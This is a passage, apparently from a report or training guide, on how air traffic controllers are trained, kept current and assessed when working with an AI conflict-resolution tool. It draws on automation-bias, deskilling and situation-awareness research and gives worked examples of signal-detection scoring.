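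At level 2A, trainees have to recognise a bad turn and stop it within 30 seconds, so the training runs should include countdowns that start while they are busy with another aircraft. A few bad turns should reach the pilot anyway, so that trainees can practise correcting them.

At level 3A, trainees should spend most of their time practising takeovers. The alert should sometimes come at the planned five minutes, sometimes later and occasionally not at all. Some runs should last well over 45 minutes with nothing for the trainee to do before the alert, because a trainee who expects an alert in the next few minutes is much more attentive than a controller three hours into a quiet shift. Trainees also need runs without the tool, since they will have to separate the traffic alone after a takeover.

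Novices should learn to solve conflicts unaided before they use the tool, because they can't recognise a bad turn until they know a good one. Evidence from medicine supports this order. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced training was markedly protective, though the sample was very small.

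Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong, so experienced controllers still need the seeded errors, though they can skip most of the basics. Experts are more likely to make Paul's mistake, because they already have firm solutions and may assume that a tool that agrees with them is using the same factors. They should spend more of the course predicting the tool's output and giving the reasons for it, especially in cases where the tool reaches their answer from different factors.

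### What general AI courses achieve

Many organisations teach staff about AI in general before training them on a particular tool. A trial in Pakistan tested how well doctors resisted wrong advice after such a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

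The doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so it matters little that GPT-4o is now an old model.

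The trial shows that a large amount of over-reliance remained after 20 hours of general training. It does not show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has a similar limitation, since all 58 doctors who completed that trial had received AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. The difference measures how much the model helped trained doctors, not the effect of the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they also rejected or overlooked some good advice.

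In a further trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average rating from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had taken AI training, so the gain came from the added information.

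A general course can teach people that a fluent answer may be wrong, but not which answers to doubt. The doctors in the first trial had to find three bad recommendations among six without knowing where errors were likely. Practice with a specific tool teaches people where to expect errors, as it did for the students who had experienced missed alarms and the online workers who had learned where the AI misjudged traffic lights. None of these experiments compared professionals who took a general course with professionals who practised with the tool, so the difference in benefit is unknown. An hour or two of general teaching seems enough for controllers, though the law may require their organisation to provide more. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one way to combine the two, by having medical students attend a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then work with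 a chatbot.

### How training can backfire

Developers tend to demonstrate a tool on conflicts it solves well. A course of such cases teaches controllers that checking is a waste of time. A slide about limitations does little to correct this, just as a warning alone did little to help the students when the aid missed its first fault. The mammogram experiment also began with correct suggestions, ten of them, to establish the system's credibility. It had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much those ten contributed to the poor results.

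Seeding too many errors also causes problems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. A controller who catches every error when a quarter of the outputs are wrong may therefore miss many when the rate is 2%. Frequent errors in training can also make controllers reject good advisories later. In the experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected people's trust, which did not follow later changes in reliability. These findings are good reasons to tell trainees the real error rate, explain that the simulator exaggerates it, and finish training with runs close to the real rate.

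The best time to introduce the first error is less clear. Earlier studies disagree on whether early or late failures damage trust more, and *How Can I Trust You?* reports that the disagreement may come from how researchers measured trust. Until researchers settle this, it makes sense to place errors both early and late, and to vary their position between trainees so that colleagues can't warn each other.

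Training can also make people use a tool more without making them better at judging it. In the traffic-light experiment, some participants who had taken the lessons also saw a live recommendation about whether to use the AI. They used the button that accepted the AI's answer for 66.5% of the pictures, compared with 25.5% for participants who had only the lessons. Their accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.9% compared with 82.6%. In the 2021 experiment, the taught group handed more questions to the AI when it was wrong than the untaught group did.

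Suppose that before training, controllers accept 80 of 95 correct advisories and three of five wrong ones, and that afterwards they accept 93 of the correct ones and all five wrong ones. Their acceptance rate has risen from 83% to 98%, but they no longer catch any of the tool's errors. An organisation that judges its course by acceptance or by trust questionnaires would count this as success.

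## Keeping skill and understanding current after the tool enters service

A controller who passed every test before the tool went live might not pass a year later. If the tool finds and solves most conflicts, the controller may get slower at separating aircraft without it, which is the skill needed to take over. The controller's understanding of the tool may also become outdated, because a change in the tool, the traffic or the procedures can make what they learned about it false. Controllers need both practice without the tool to maintain their skill and briefings to correct outdated beliefs, because neither can replace the other.

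### Doctors who got used to AI

Bainbridge expected skills to fade without use, but few studies have yet measured this with AI tools. The best-known one is on colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days but not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

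The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and the association remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

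The study had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it before. That difference could be chance, or a change in patients or pace could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

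Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a tool become less motivated and less focused without it. In a later reply to letters about the study, they described their work as hypothesis-generating.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before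 the AI.

This does not rule out skill loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. They also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish arrangement is closer to a controller's takeover, which happens without warning during work that normally includes the tool.

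### Pilots and other operators

In aviation, the results depend on the skill tested. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which works out the control inputs) switched off. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing a failed instrument. Without the flight management computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet.

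Inside Science quotes Casner calling the building and updating of that mental picture "flat-out intellectual work". Most of a controller's job is work of this kind. But the experiment had no earlier measurements and no comparison group of pilots who normally flew without automation, so it shows a weakness but doesn't prove that automation caused it.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) found that manual skills fade too. Among 126 airline pilots who flew a manual approach, those on long-haul fleets did worse, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month and also use automation intensively, so the fleet comparison cannot separate the effects of infrequent practice and automation. The finding about recent practice suggests that an organisation should not excuse its most senior controllers from refresher training.

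The best causal evidence comes from a randomised flight-planning experiment at Iowa State University, described in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*. Participants planned a flight manually, did three practice trials, then planned manually again, with two weeks between trials. Performance declined most among those who had practised only with automation and least among those who had practised only manually, with those who alternated in between. This supports regular work without the tool, although planning a flight has little of the time pressure of a busy sector.

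People who use a tool for a long time can also forget how to do whole tasks. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This was a failure to learn rather than forgetting, and it is the more likely problem for controllers who qualify after the tool arrives.

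Evidence from controllers themselves is very limited. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, describes a growing concern that AI will weaken manual conflict resolution and decision-making under pressure. This concern is reasonable, but it describes an expected effect rather than a measured one.

### How a better tool can lead to more errors

Knowledge of a tool may fade faster than knowledge of the job. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, tested eight pilots who were flying regularly, eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the flight management and autopilot systems work together seemed to fade most, while pilots retained their knowledge of standard flight profiles and local terrain. The groups were small, and the inactive pilots had stopped flying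 altogether, so the results are weak evidence about people who use automation every day. Still, a controller might remember how to separate two aircraft but forget that the tool assumes aircraft will hold their present level.

An update to a tool can make a controller's mental model of it wrong, even if the controller has forgotten nothing. People who work with an AI learn when to trust it, and a new version that is more accurate on average may fail in cases where they had learned to rely on it. In experiments with online workers, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that such updates could make the person and the AI perform worse together (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019). They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

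Suppose an early version of the conflict tool gives the right advisory in 900 of 1,000 test conflicts, or 90%. All 100 errors involve a climbing or descending aircraft, and controllers have learned to check those conflicts carefully. The developer retrains the tool, and accuracy rises to 93%. The new version corrects 60 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones, all between level aircraft on nearly parallel tracks. It is still right in 870 of the 900 conflicts that the old version got right, a compatibility of 96.7%.

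Now assume that controllers catch 80% of errors in traffic they distrust and 20% in traffic they trust:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right advisories | 900 | 930 |
| Errors with a climbing or descending aircraft | 100 | 40 |
| Errors with level aircraft on nearly parallel tracks | 0 | 30 |
| Errors that controllers miss | 20 | 8 + 24 = 32 |

After the update, the tool makes 30 fewer errors, but controllers miss 12 more. To bring the number missed back down to 20, training would have to raise the share of new errors that controllers catch from 20% to 60%. At 80%, they would miss only 14, and the update would be an improvement.

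The developer can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during retraining, as Bansal and colleagues proposed, but this may reduce accuracy. Adding more training data does not reliably help. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) reports that training on large, noisy datasets can reduce compatibility even while accuracy rises.

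Controllers can't be expected to notice the new errors on their own. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, few participants reported a much steeper decline without being asked.

A mental model can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. A new route may bring traffic that was rare in the training data. A new procedure may let controllers give more instructions by voice without entering them, so the tool more often works from an outdated plan. Someone therefore has to review changes to the airspace and procedures for their effect on the tool, as well as changes to the tool itself.

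### Practising without the tool

Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution yet. The most common proposal is scheduled work with the tool off. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend doing this in routine work or in simulation, and measuring performance with and without the AI separately. A combined figure could look excellent even as controllers got steadily worse at detecting conflicts without the tool.

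During a quiet period in live traffic, the supervisor can hide the tool's conflicts and advisories but leave the separate short-term conflict alert on. The controller then has to find conflicts as well as solve them. If the tool still highlights two conflicting aircraft and hides only the suggested 15-degree turn, the controller gets no practice at noticing the conflict. The tool can keep running out of the controller's view so that an instructor can later compare the conflicts it found with those the controller found.

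Quiet periods don't prepare controllers to take over in a storm, so they also need surprise failures in the simulator. They should know that a session may include a failure, but not when or what kind, and some sessions should have none. Casner and colleagues disabled the cockpit warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced instrument faults. An instructor can do the same by letting traffic go outside the tool's operating limits without an alert.

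These sessions also measure how long a controller needs to take over. In the earlier time budget, the controller took 125 seconds, which left a margin of 38 seconds for the 30-degree turn. If the same controller now takes 150 seconds, the margin falls to 13 seconds. That is a good reason to schedule more practice, even if the controller resolved every conflict in the session.

### Briefing controllers on an update

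EASA's proposed rules for AI would not let a tool in a certified environment keep learning during operations, according to EASA comments quoted in *Navigating the Runway*, from the aviation training publisher Halldale. Developers would retrain the tool offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. This would give the organisation time to brief controllers before it goes live.

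A release note that reports a rise in accuracy from 90% to 93% gives controllers nothing to act on, and may encourage them to check less. The briefing should instead describe what the tool now does differently. For the invented update, it could consist of three points:

- **Level aircraft on nearly parallel tracks:** the advised turn is now sometimes too small. Check the predicted distance before accepting.
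- **Climbing or descending aircraft:** the tool makes fewer than half as many errors as before. Keep checking.
- **Storms:** no change. The tool still has no weather data.

The last point is included because controllers may assume a new version has fixed every known weakness. The briefing should also present a few recorded conflicts with the old and new advisories side by side, and ask controllers to predict each new advisory before they see it.

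Not every update needs this much attention, and controllers who receive a long briefing for each minor change will stop reading them. A simple rule is to ask whether the controller should now act differently and, if so, whether the change affects errors, deadlines or authority that they rely on:

| What the update changes | What controllers need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects what they should do | A notice | The same advisories appear half a second sooner |
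| Something they should do differently, but no new errors in traffic they trust | A briefing with recorded cases | The tool now prefers changes of level to turns, so controllers check the levels above and below |
| New errors in traffic they trust, a shorter deadline, or a change in who acts | A briefing, then a new check in the simulator | The errors on nearly parallel tracks, or a veto countdown cut from 30 seconds to 20 |

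The update from 90% to 93% therefore needs a new check, even though the tool improved. A few scattered new errors would not require one, because they would have no pattern for controllers to learn. The developer should still investigate them.

Each update should be compared with the version on which each controller last trained, as well as with the previous release. Four updates that each introduce ten new errors per 1,000 cases may each seem too small to need a briefing, but a controller returning from a long absence could face up to 40 unfamiliar errors per 1,000 cases.

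### How often to refresh

There appear to be no published measurements of how quickly en-route controllers lose skill while using an AI tool, so any fixed interval rests largely on custom. The limits for pilots have a somewhat better basis. Today's rules let pilots go six months without flying before they lose the right to fly on instruments, and Casner and colleagues see the influence of a 1971 experiment in those rules. In that experiment, pilots' hand skills had held up well after four months without flying, but their cognitive skills had significantly deteriorated. The six-month limit is longer than that gap, and because the pilots were retested only once, the decline may have begun even earlier.

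*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) is the closest study of controllers. Five military controllers, one of them still a student, handled a complex scenario in a simulator, then a similar one after two to four months without training. Their average score was 7.0 out of 10 both times. The researchers concluded that controllers with intermediate or expert experience should show no decay for at least four months.

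That conclusion is based on three people, two of whom were controlling live traffic between the tests. Another participant, an instructor at novice level, scored 7 for complex traffic after 18 months without it but only 5 after three and a half months, when the instructor had slept less than usual the night before. None of the controllers was using an AI tool. The study is more useful for the warning signs it describes, such as a controller who watches the aircraft in conflict and stops scanning the rest.

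A reasonable starting point would be an hour of live work without the tool every two weeks and a simulator session every three months. Both intervals are judgements. The three-month interval is based on the Polish doctors' results, which worsened within that time, although the AI may not have been the cause. The only basis for the two-week interval is that it is short enough for the sessions to become a regular part of the roster. Controllers at EASA's level 3A need more simulator time than those at 1B, who still decide what to do about every conflict. Novices and people returning from leave should also start with shorter intervals.

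Controllers should not decide how often they need refresher training by how confident they feel. Lubold and colleagues found discrepancies between what pilots thought they did in the simulator and what they actually did. Half of the 24 pilots also had trouble programming or checking a holding pattern, regardless of how long they had been away, so having worked a recent shift does not guarantee skill either.

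An organisation can test how often controllers need simulator sessions instead of setting the interval by custom. With 60 controllers, it could randomly assign 30 to a session every three months and 30 to one every six, then compare their takeover times and missed conflicts after a year. Groups of 30 would reveal only a large difference, so several organisations would have to pool their results before anyone could safely adopt the longer interval.

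## Measuring whether controllers understand the tool

### Why "I understood it" is weak evidence

The quickest way to measure understanding is to ask controllers whether they understand. In the MAHALO trial, Westin and colleagues had controllers rate a single statement, "I can understand why the system suggested that solution", from 1 to 6. Paul would have given it a 6, although he was wrong about why the tool chose the right turn.

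People often believe they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes how researchers applied this idea to AI, arguing that simplified explanations of single outputs can lead users to overestimate how well they understand the model. The ARTIMATION experiment may be an example from air traffic control. Experts rated their understanding of how the tool had produced its solution highest with the black box, the display that gave them the least information about that process.

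Ratings of trust can miss changes in behaviour too. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, these participants switched to the advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Yet the two groups rated their trust in the AI almost identically, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

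*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they trusted the AI and meant to rely on it followed its advice more often, but the link was moderate. Their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice and about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations.

An assessor who wants to know whether controllers understand a tool therefore has to give them something they can get wrong.

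### Predicting what the tool will do

A prediction test uses the worked cases from training as exam questions. Before the advisory appears, the controller predicts which aircraft the tool will turn, in which direction and by roughly what angle. The answer is correct if the aircraft and direction match the advisory and the angle falls within a fixed tolerance, such as 5 degrees. The test is cheap, needs no simulator and produces a clear score.

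The main fault of asking controllers to predict what the tool will do is that they can score well by describing their own plans. Suppose the tool would choose the same solution as a controller in 16 conflicts out of 20. A controller who gives their own solution every time would get 16 right, which is the pass mark in the sample training programme, without knowing anything about the tool. The assessor should therefore ask both "What would you do?" and "What will the tool do?" for each conflict, and separately score the conflicts where the controller's solution differs from the tool's. These conflicts should make up at least half the test.

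In a harder version of the test, the assessor changes one input and asks how the output would change. For aircraft A and B, the assessor could ask what the tool would advise if the storms lay to the right instead of the left. Mara would say it would still advise the right turn, while Paul would expect a left turn. Both had predicted the original advisory correctly, so only the second question reveals Paul's mistake.

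The questions should include some inputs that the tool uses, such as the forecast wind, and some that it ignores, such as storms. A controller who expects a change that does not happen assumes the tool has information it lacks, while one who expects no change when there is one has overlooked something the tool responds to. These errors call for different lessons. The developer can produce the answer key by running the tool on the altered traffic, which is safer than relying on someone's opinion of what it would do.

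These questions give hints (asking about storms suggests that storms matter), so they should come after any simulator test of the same limits. They also give controllers time to think, so a good score does not show that a controller would remember the weather during a busy half hour.

Understanding can also be tested by having people choose between models. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) showed participants explanations from three models and asked which model would be the most accurate on new data. It collected ratings of comprehension separately. Before buying a tool, an organisation could show controllers advisories with explanations from two versions and ask which version would make fewer errors with climbing aircraft. The result would be better evidence about the explanations than about any one controller.

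### Finding and diagnosing seeded errors

Tests with seeded errors come closest to the controller's real job. For each error, the assessor records whether the controller noticed it, how long that took, whether the response was safe, and whether the controller can say afterwards what was wrong.

Time matters because a correct answer can come too late. At EASA's level 2A, a controller who recognises a bad turn after 35 seconds has missed the 30-second veto. The assessor should record a missed veto even if the controller then corrects the turn by radio, and score the recovery separately.

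The diagnosis matters because controllers sometimes reject a bad advisory for a reason unrelated to its flaw. Suppose the tool advises a turn towards a storm, and a controller rejects it because the predicted separation is smaller than they like. The log records a caught error, but the controller would probably accept the next turn towards a storm if the separation were larger. Asking "What was wrong with that advisory?" in the debriefing reveals the controller's reason.

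This test yields few data points. An assessor can ask for 20 predictions in half an hour, but a realistic simulator run has room for only a few errors. Controllers also look harder for errors when they know they are being tested, so the results probably show their best performance.

### Teach-back and drawn mental models

In a teach-back, the controller explains the tool to someone else, such as a trainee. The assessor compares the explanation with a list of facts the controller needs to know and marks each as correct, missing or wrong. A wrong statement is worse than a missing one, because a controller who never mentions weather may still check it, but one who says the tool "keeps aircraft out of storms" probably will not.

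Controllers can also draw a diagram of the tool, with inputs on one side, outputs on the other and arrows showing what affects what. An arrow from the weather display to the advisory would reveal Paul's theory immediately. Drawings are also useful for comparing controllers across a group. If 20 of 30 controllers draw the same false arrow, the display or the course was probably misleading.

Both methods can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to ask about, which a test with set answers can't do, but they are harder to score. Two assessors should mark each answer independently, and unclear items need rewriting if the assessors often disagree. Fluent speakers may get credit for sounding sure, and a controller who explains the tool perfectly may still be slow to recognise a bad turn. Teach-back is therefore better for finding out why a controller failed another test than for deciding who is ready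 to use the tool.

### Questions during a simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what a controller knows at a particular moment. The assessor pauses the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions about perception, understanding and projection, the three levels in Endsley's definition of situation awareness. The answers are then scored against the simulator's records.

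*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) gives an example from a nuclear control room, where researchers paused a simulated accident twice. After the first alarm, they asked operators what type of accident they thought had occurred and whether the reactor would shut down. Later they asked for the current range of the primary circuit's pressure and whether it was rising, falling or stable. Operators could answer "uncertain" to several of the questions, which helps separate those who know they have lost track from those who are confidently wrong.

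Assessors who use yes-or-no questions have to allow for guessing. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) asked 18 such questions at each pause, six for each level of awareness, and drew them at random from a bank of 91 so that participants could not prepare. Someone who guesses every time will get nine right on average. A score of 14 is five above that average, out of a possible nine, so the score corrected for guessing is 56%, compared with a raw score of 78%.

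Standard SAGAT questions for controllers cover the traffic. To test understanding of the tool, the assessor has to add questions about it:

- **Perception:** Which aircraft has the tool turned in the last two minutes?
- **Understanding:** Why has it given no advisory for aircraft C and D?
- **Projection:** What will it do if C starts to climb?

SAGAT is especially useful for takeovers at level 3A. The earlier time budget allowed the controller 60 seconds to rebuild the picture of the traffic. An assessor can check this allowance by pausing different runs 30, 60 or 90 seconds after the alert and finding out when most answers become correct. The assessor needs separate runs to measure how quickly the controller takes over, because a pause ruins the timing.

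The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The assessor signals that a question is waiting, the controller accepts it when ready, and the main measure is the time from acceptance to a correct answer. Controllers can look things up, as they do at work, so knowing where to look also counts. But the question competes with the traffic for the controller's attention, so a slow answer may mean a poor understanding of the traffic or just a busy moment. A question about an aircraft can also draw attention to a conflict the controller had missed.

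SAGAT is awkward to use but has the most extensive evidence of validity among measures of situation awareness. Awareness, however, predicts performance only loosely. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of awareness and performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. Showing that a display makes traffic safer therefore requires measuring safety directly, even if the display improves SAGAT scores.

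### Rating scales

Some questionnaires also produce a score for situation awareness. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten items after a run. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the score as U − (D − S), where U is how well the person understood the situation, D is the demand on their attention and S is how much attention they had available. Ratings of 18 for U, 12 for D and 15 for S give a score of 21. A controller who never noticed aircraft C could give the same ratings, because their ratings can't account for an aircraft they don't know about.

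Ratings suit questions about the controller's experience. Only the controller can say whether an explanation was annoying, too long or hard to read, and a satisfaction scale is a quick way to ask. Workload scales measure how much effort an explanation takes. The NASA Task Load Index, for example, covers six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. These scales are worth using alongside tests of awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. A display that conveys more information may therefore not improve awareness if it also overloads the controller.

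Trust is harder to interpret, because a high rating is good only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it. One solution is to ask controllers to estimate how often the tool is right in different conditions, then check their answers against its record. On the invented card from the training course, the tool's advisories were right in 99.5% of cases with level aircraft and no storms, 92% with an aircraft changing level and 84% near storms. If Ines answers 98% for all three, her overall trust is about right, but she trusts the tool too much when an aircraft is changing level or storms are near. Mara's answers of 99%, 90% and 80% are close to the correct figure in each case.

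### Eye tracking and brain measures

An eye tracker records where a controller looks, for how long and in what order. Unlike a click log, it can show whether the controller looked at the weather display before accepting a turn. That makes it valuable at level 2A, where the controller accepts a turn by doing nothing.

Eye tracking can prove that a controller skipped a check, but it cannot prove that a completed check worked, because people can look at information without understanding it. In the spacecraft experiment, some students opened all the information that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and still accepted the diagnosis.

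Researchers can estimate workload from brain activity, as in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, but this does not test understanding. Some have tried to detect situation awareness itself. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (Shen, 2026) reports on 31 people doing a simulated multitasking exercise that paused for questions. Statistical models used data from body sensors, chiefly EEG and eye tracking, to predict whether a person's awareness was high or low. The models beat simple guessing rules for perception and understanding, but for projection, which controllers need most for finding conflicts, they did no significantly better than always giving the same answer. They also predicted scores on questions about the task rather than knowledge of an AI tool.

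For now, brain measures suit research on workload. They are not a sound basis for judging whether a controller understands a tool.

### Discernment and bias

Knowledge tests don't show whether controllers use what they know when they accept or reject advisories. Neither does the acceptance rate, as earlier examples showed. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of discernment, which is how well people tell right advisories from wrong ones, and bias, which is how readily they accept advisories in general.

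To apply it, treat a correct advisory as the signal and acceptance as the answer "yes". The hit rate, H, is the share of right advisories that controllers accept. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong advisories that they accept. Discernment (d') and bias (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% becomes about 2 and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the scale near its ends, so an improvement from 95% to 99% raises z much more than one from 50% to 54%.

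We can imagine that each advisory gives the controller an impression of how sound it is. Right advisories seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sound too. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and that when it is zero a person cannot tell right advisories from wrong ones. The bias, c, measures where the controller sets the threshold for accepting an advisory. A negative value means a tendency to accept, and a positive value a tendency to reject.

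Suppose controllers receive 240 advisories, of which 192 are right and 48 are wrong, first without explanations and then, in comparable traffic, with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted | 180 of 192 (H = 93.8%) | 186 of 192 (H = 96.9%) |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 18 of 48 (F = 37.5%) | 24 of 48 (F = 50%) |
| z(H) | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| z(F) | −0.32 | 0 |
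| Discernment, d' | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| Bias, c | −0.61 | −0.93 |
| All advisories accepted | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Right decisions | 210 of 240 | 210 of 240 |

Acceptance rose by five percentage points, but discernment hardly changed. The explanations made controllers more willing to accept any advisory, so they accepted six more right advisories and six more wrong ones. The number of right decisions stayed the same. But if rejecting a right advisory adds a few miles to a flight and accepting a wrong one brings two aircraft too close together, the controllers were safer without the explanations. With 48 wrong advisories, each value of d' has a margin of error of about 0.5, so a real trial of this size could miss a moderate change.

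Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern in a real experiment. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, each with an explanation. The fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. Those rates correspond to a small rise in d', from 0.31 to 0.38, and a larger shift in c, from −0.31 to −0.56.

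Accuracy still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people have become better at spotting errors.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. A conflict tool that displays two matching predictions could mislead controllers in the same way if both predictions rely on the same wind forecast.

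### How much bias is right

Whether a controller's bias is too high or too low depends on the stakes and how often the advisories are wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best cut-off in tests where people look for planted errors in AI-assisted work. Adapted to advisories, the formula multiplies the ratio of wrong advisories to right ones by how many times worse it is to accept a wrong advisory than to reject a right one. The best value of c is the natural logarithm of that product, divided by d'.

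In the example, 20% of advisories are wrong. If accepting a wrong advisory is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best c is ln(0.25) ÷ 1.85, or −0.75, which lies between the two observed values. If accepting a wrong advisory is ten times worse, the best c is ln(2.5) ÷ 1.85, or about +0.5, and the controllers are far too ready to accept in both conditions. If only 2% of advisories are wrong in service and accepting a wrong one is still ten times worse, the best c is about −0.86, close to the value observed with explanations.

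A trial with many seeded errors can't show by itself whether controllers will be too trusting at work. They may also behave differently when errors are rare. The assessor should report d' and c separately, state the error rate, and ask the organisation to decide how much worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject correct advice. A ratio of ten to one is arbitrary, and a mistake that could lead to a loss of separation may deserve a much higher one.

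Three practical problems arise in scoring:

- **Perfect scores.** If a controller accepts none of the wrong advisories, F is zero and z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. In the sample training test, with 36 right advisories and four wrong ones, a perfect score gives a d' of 3.5. Missing one error lowers it to 2.7. Four errors are too few for a reliable d' for one person.
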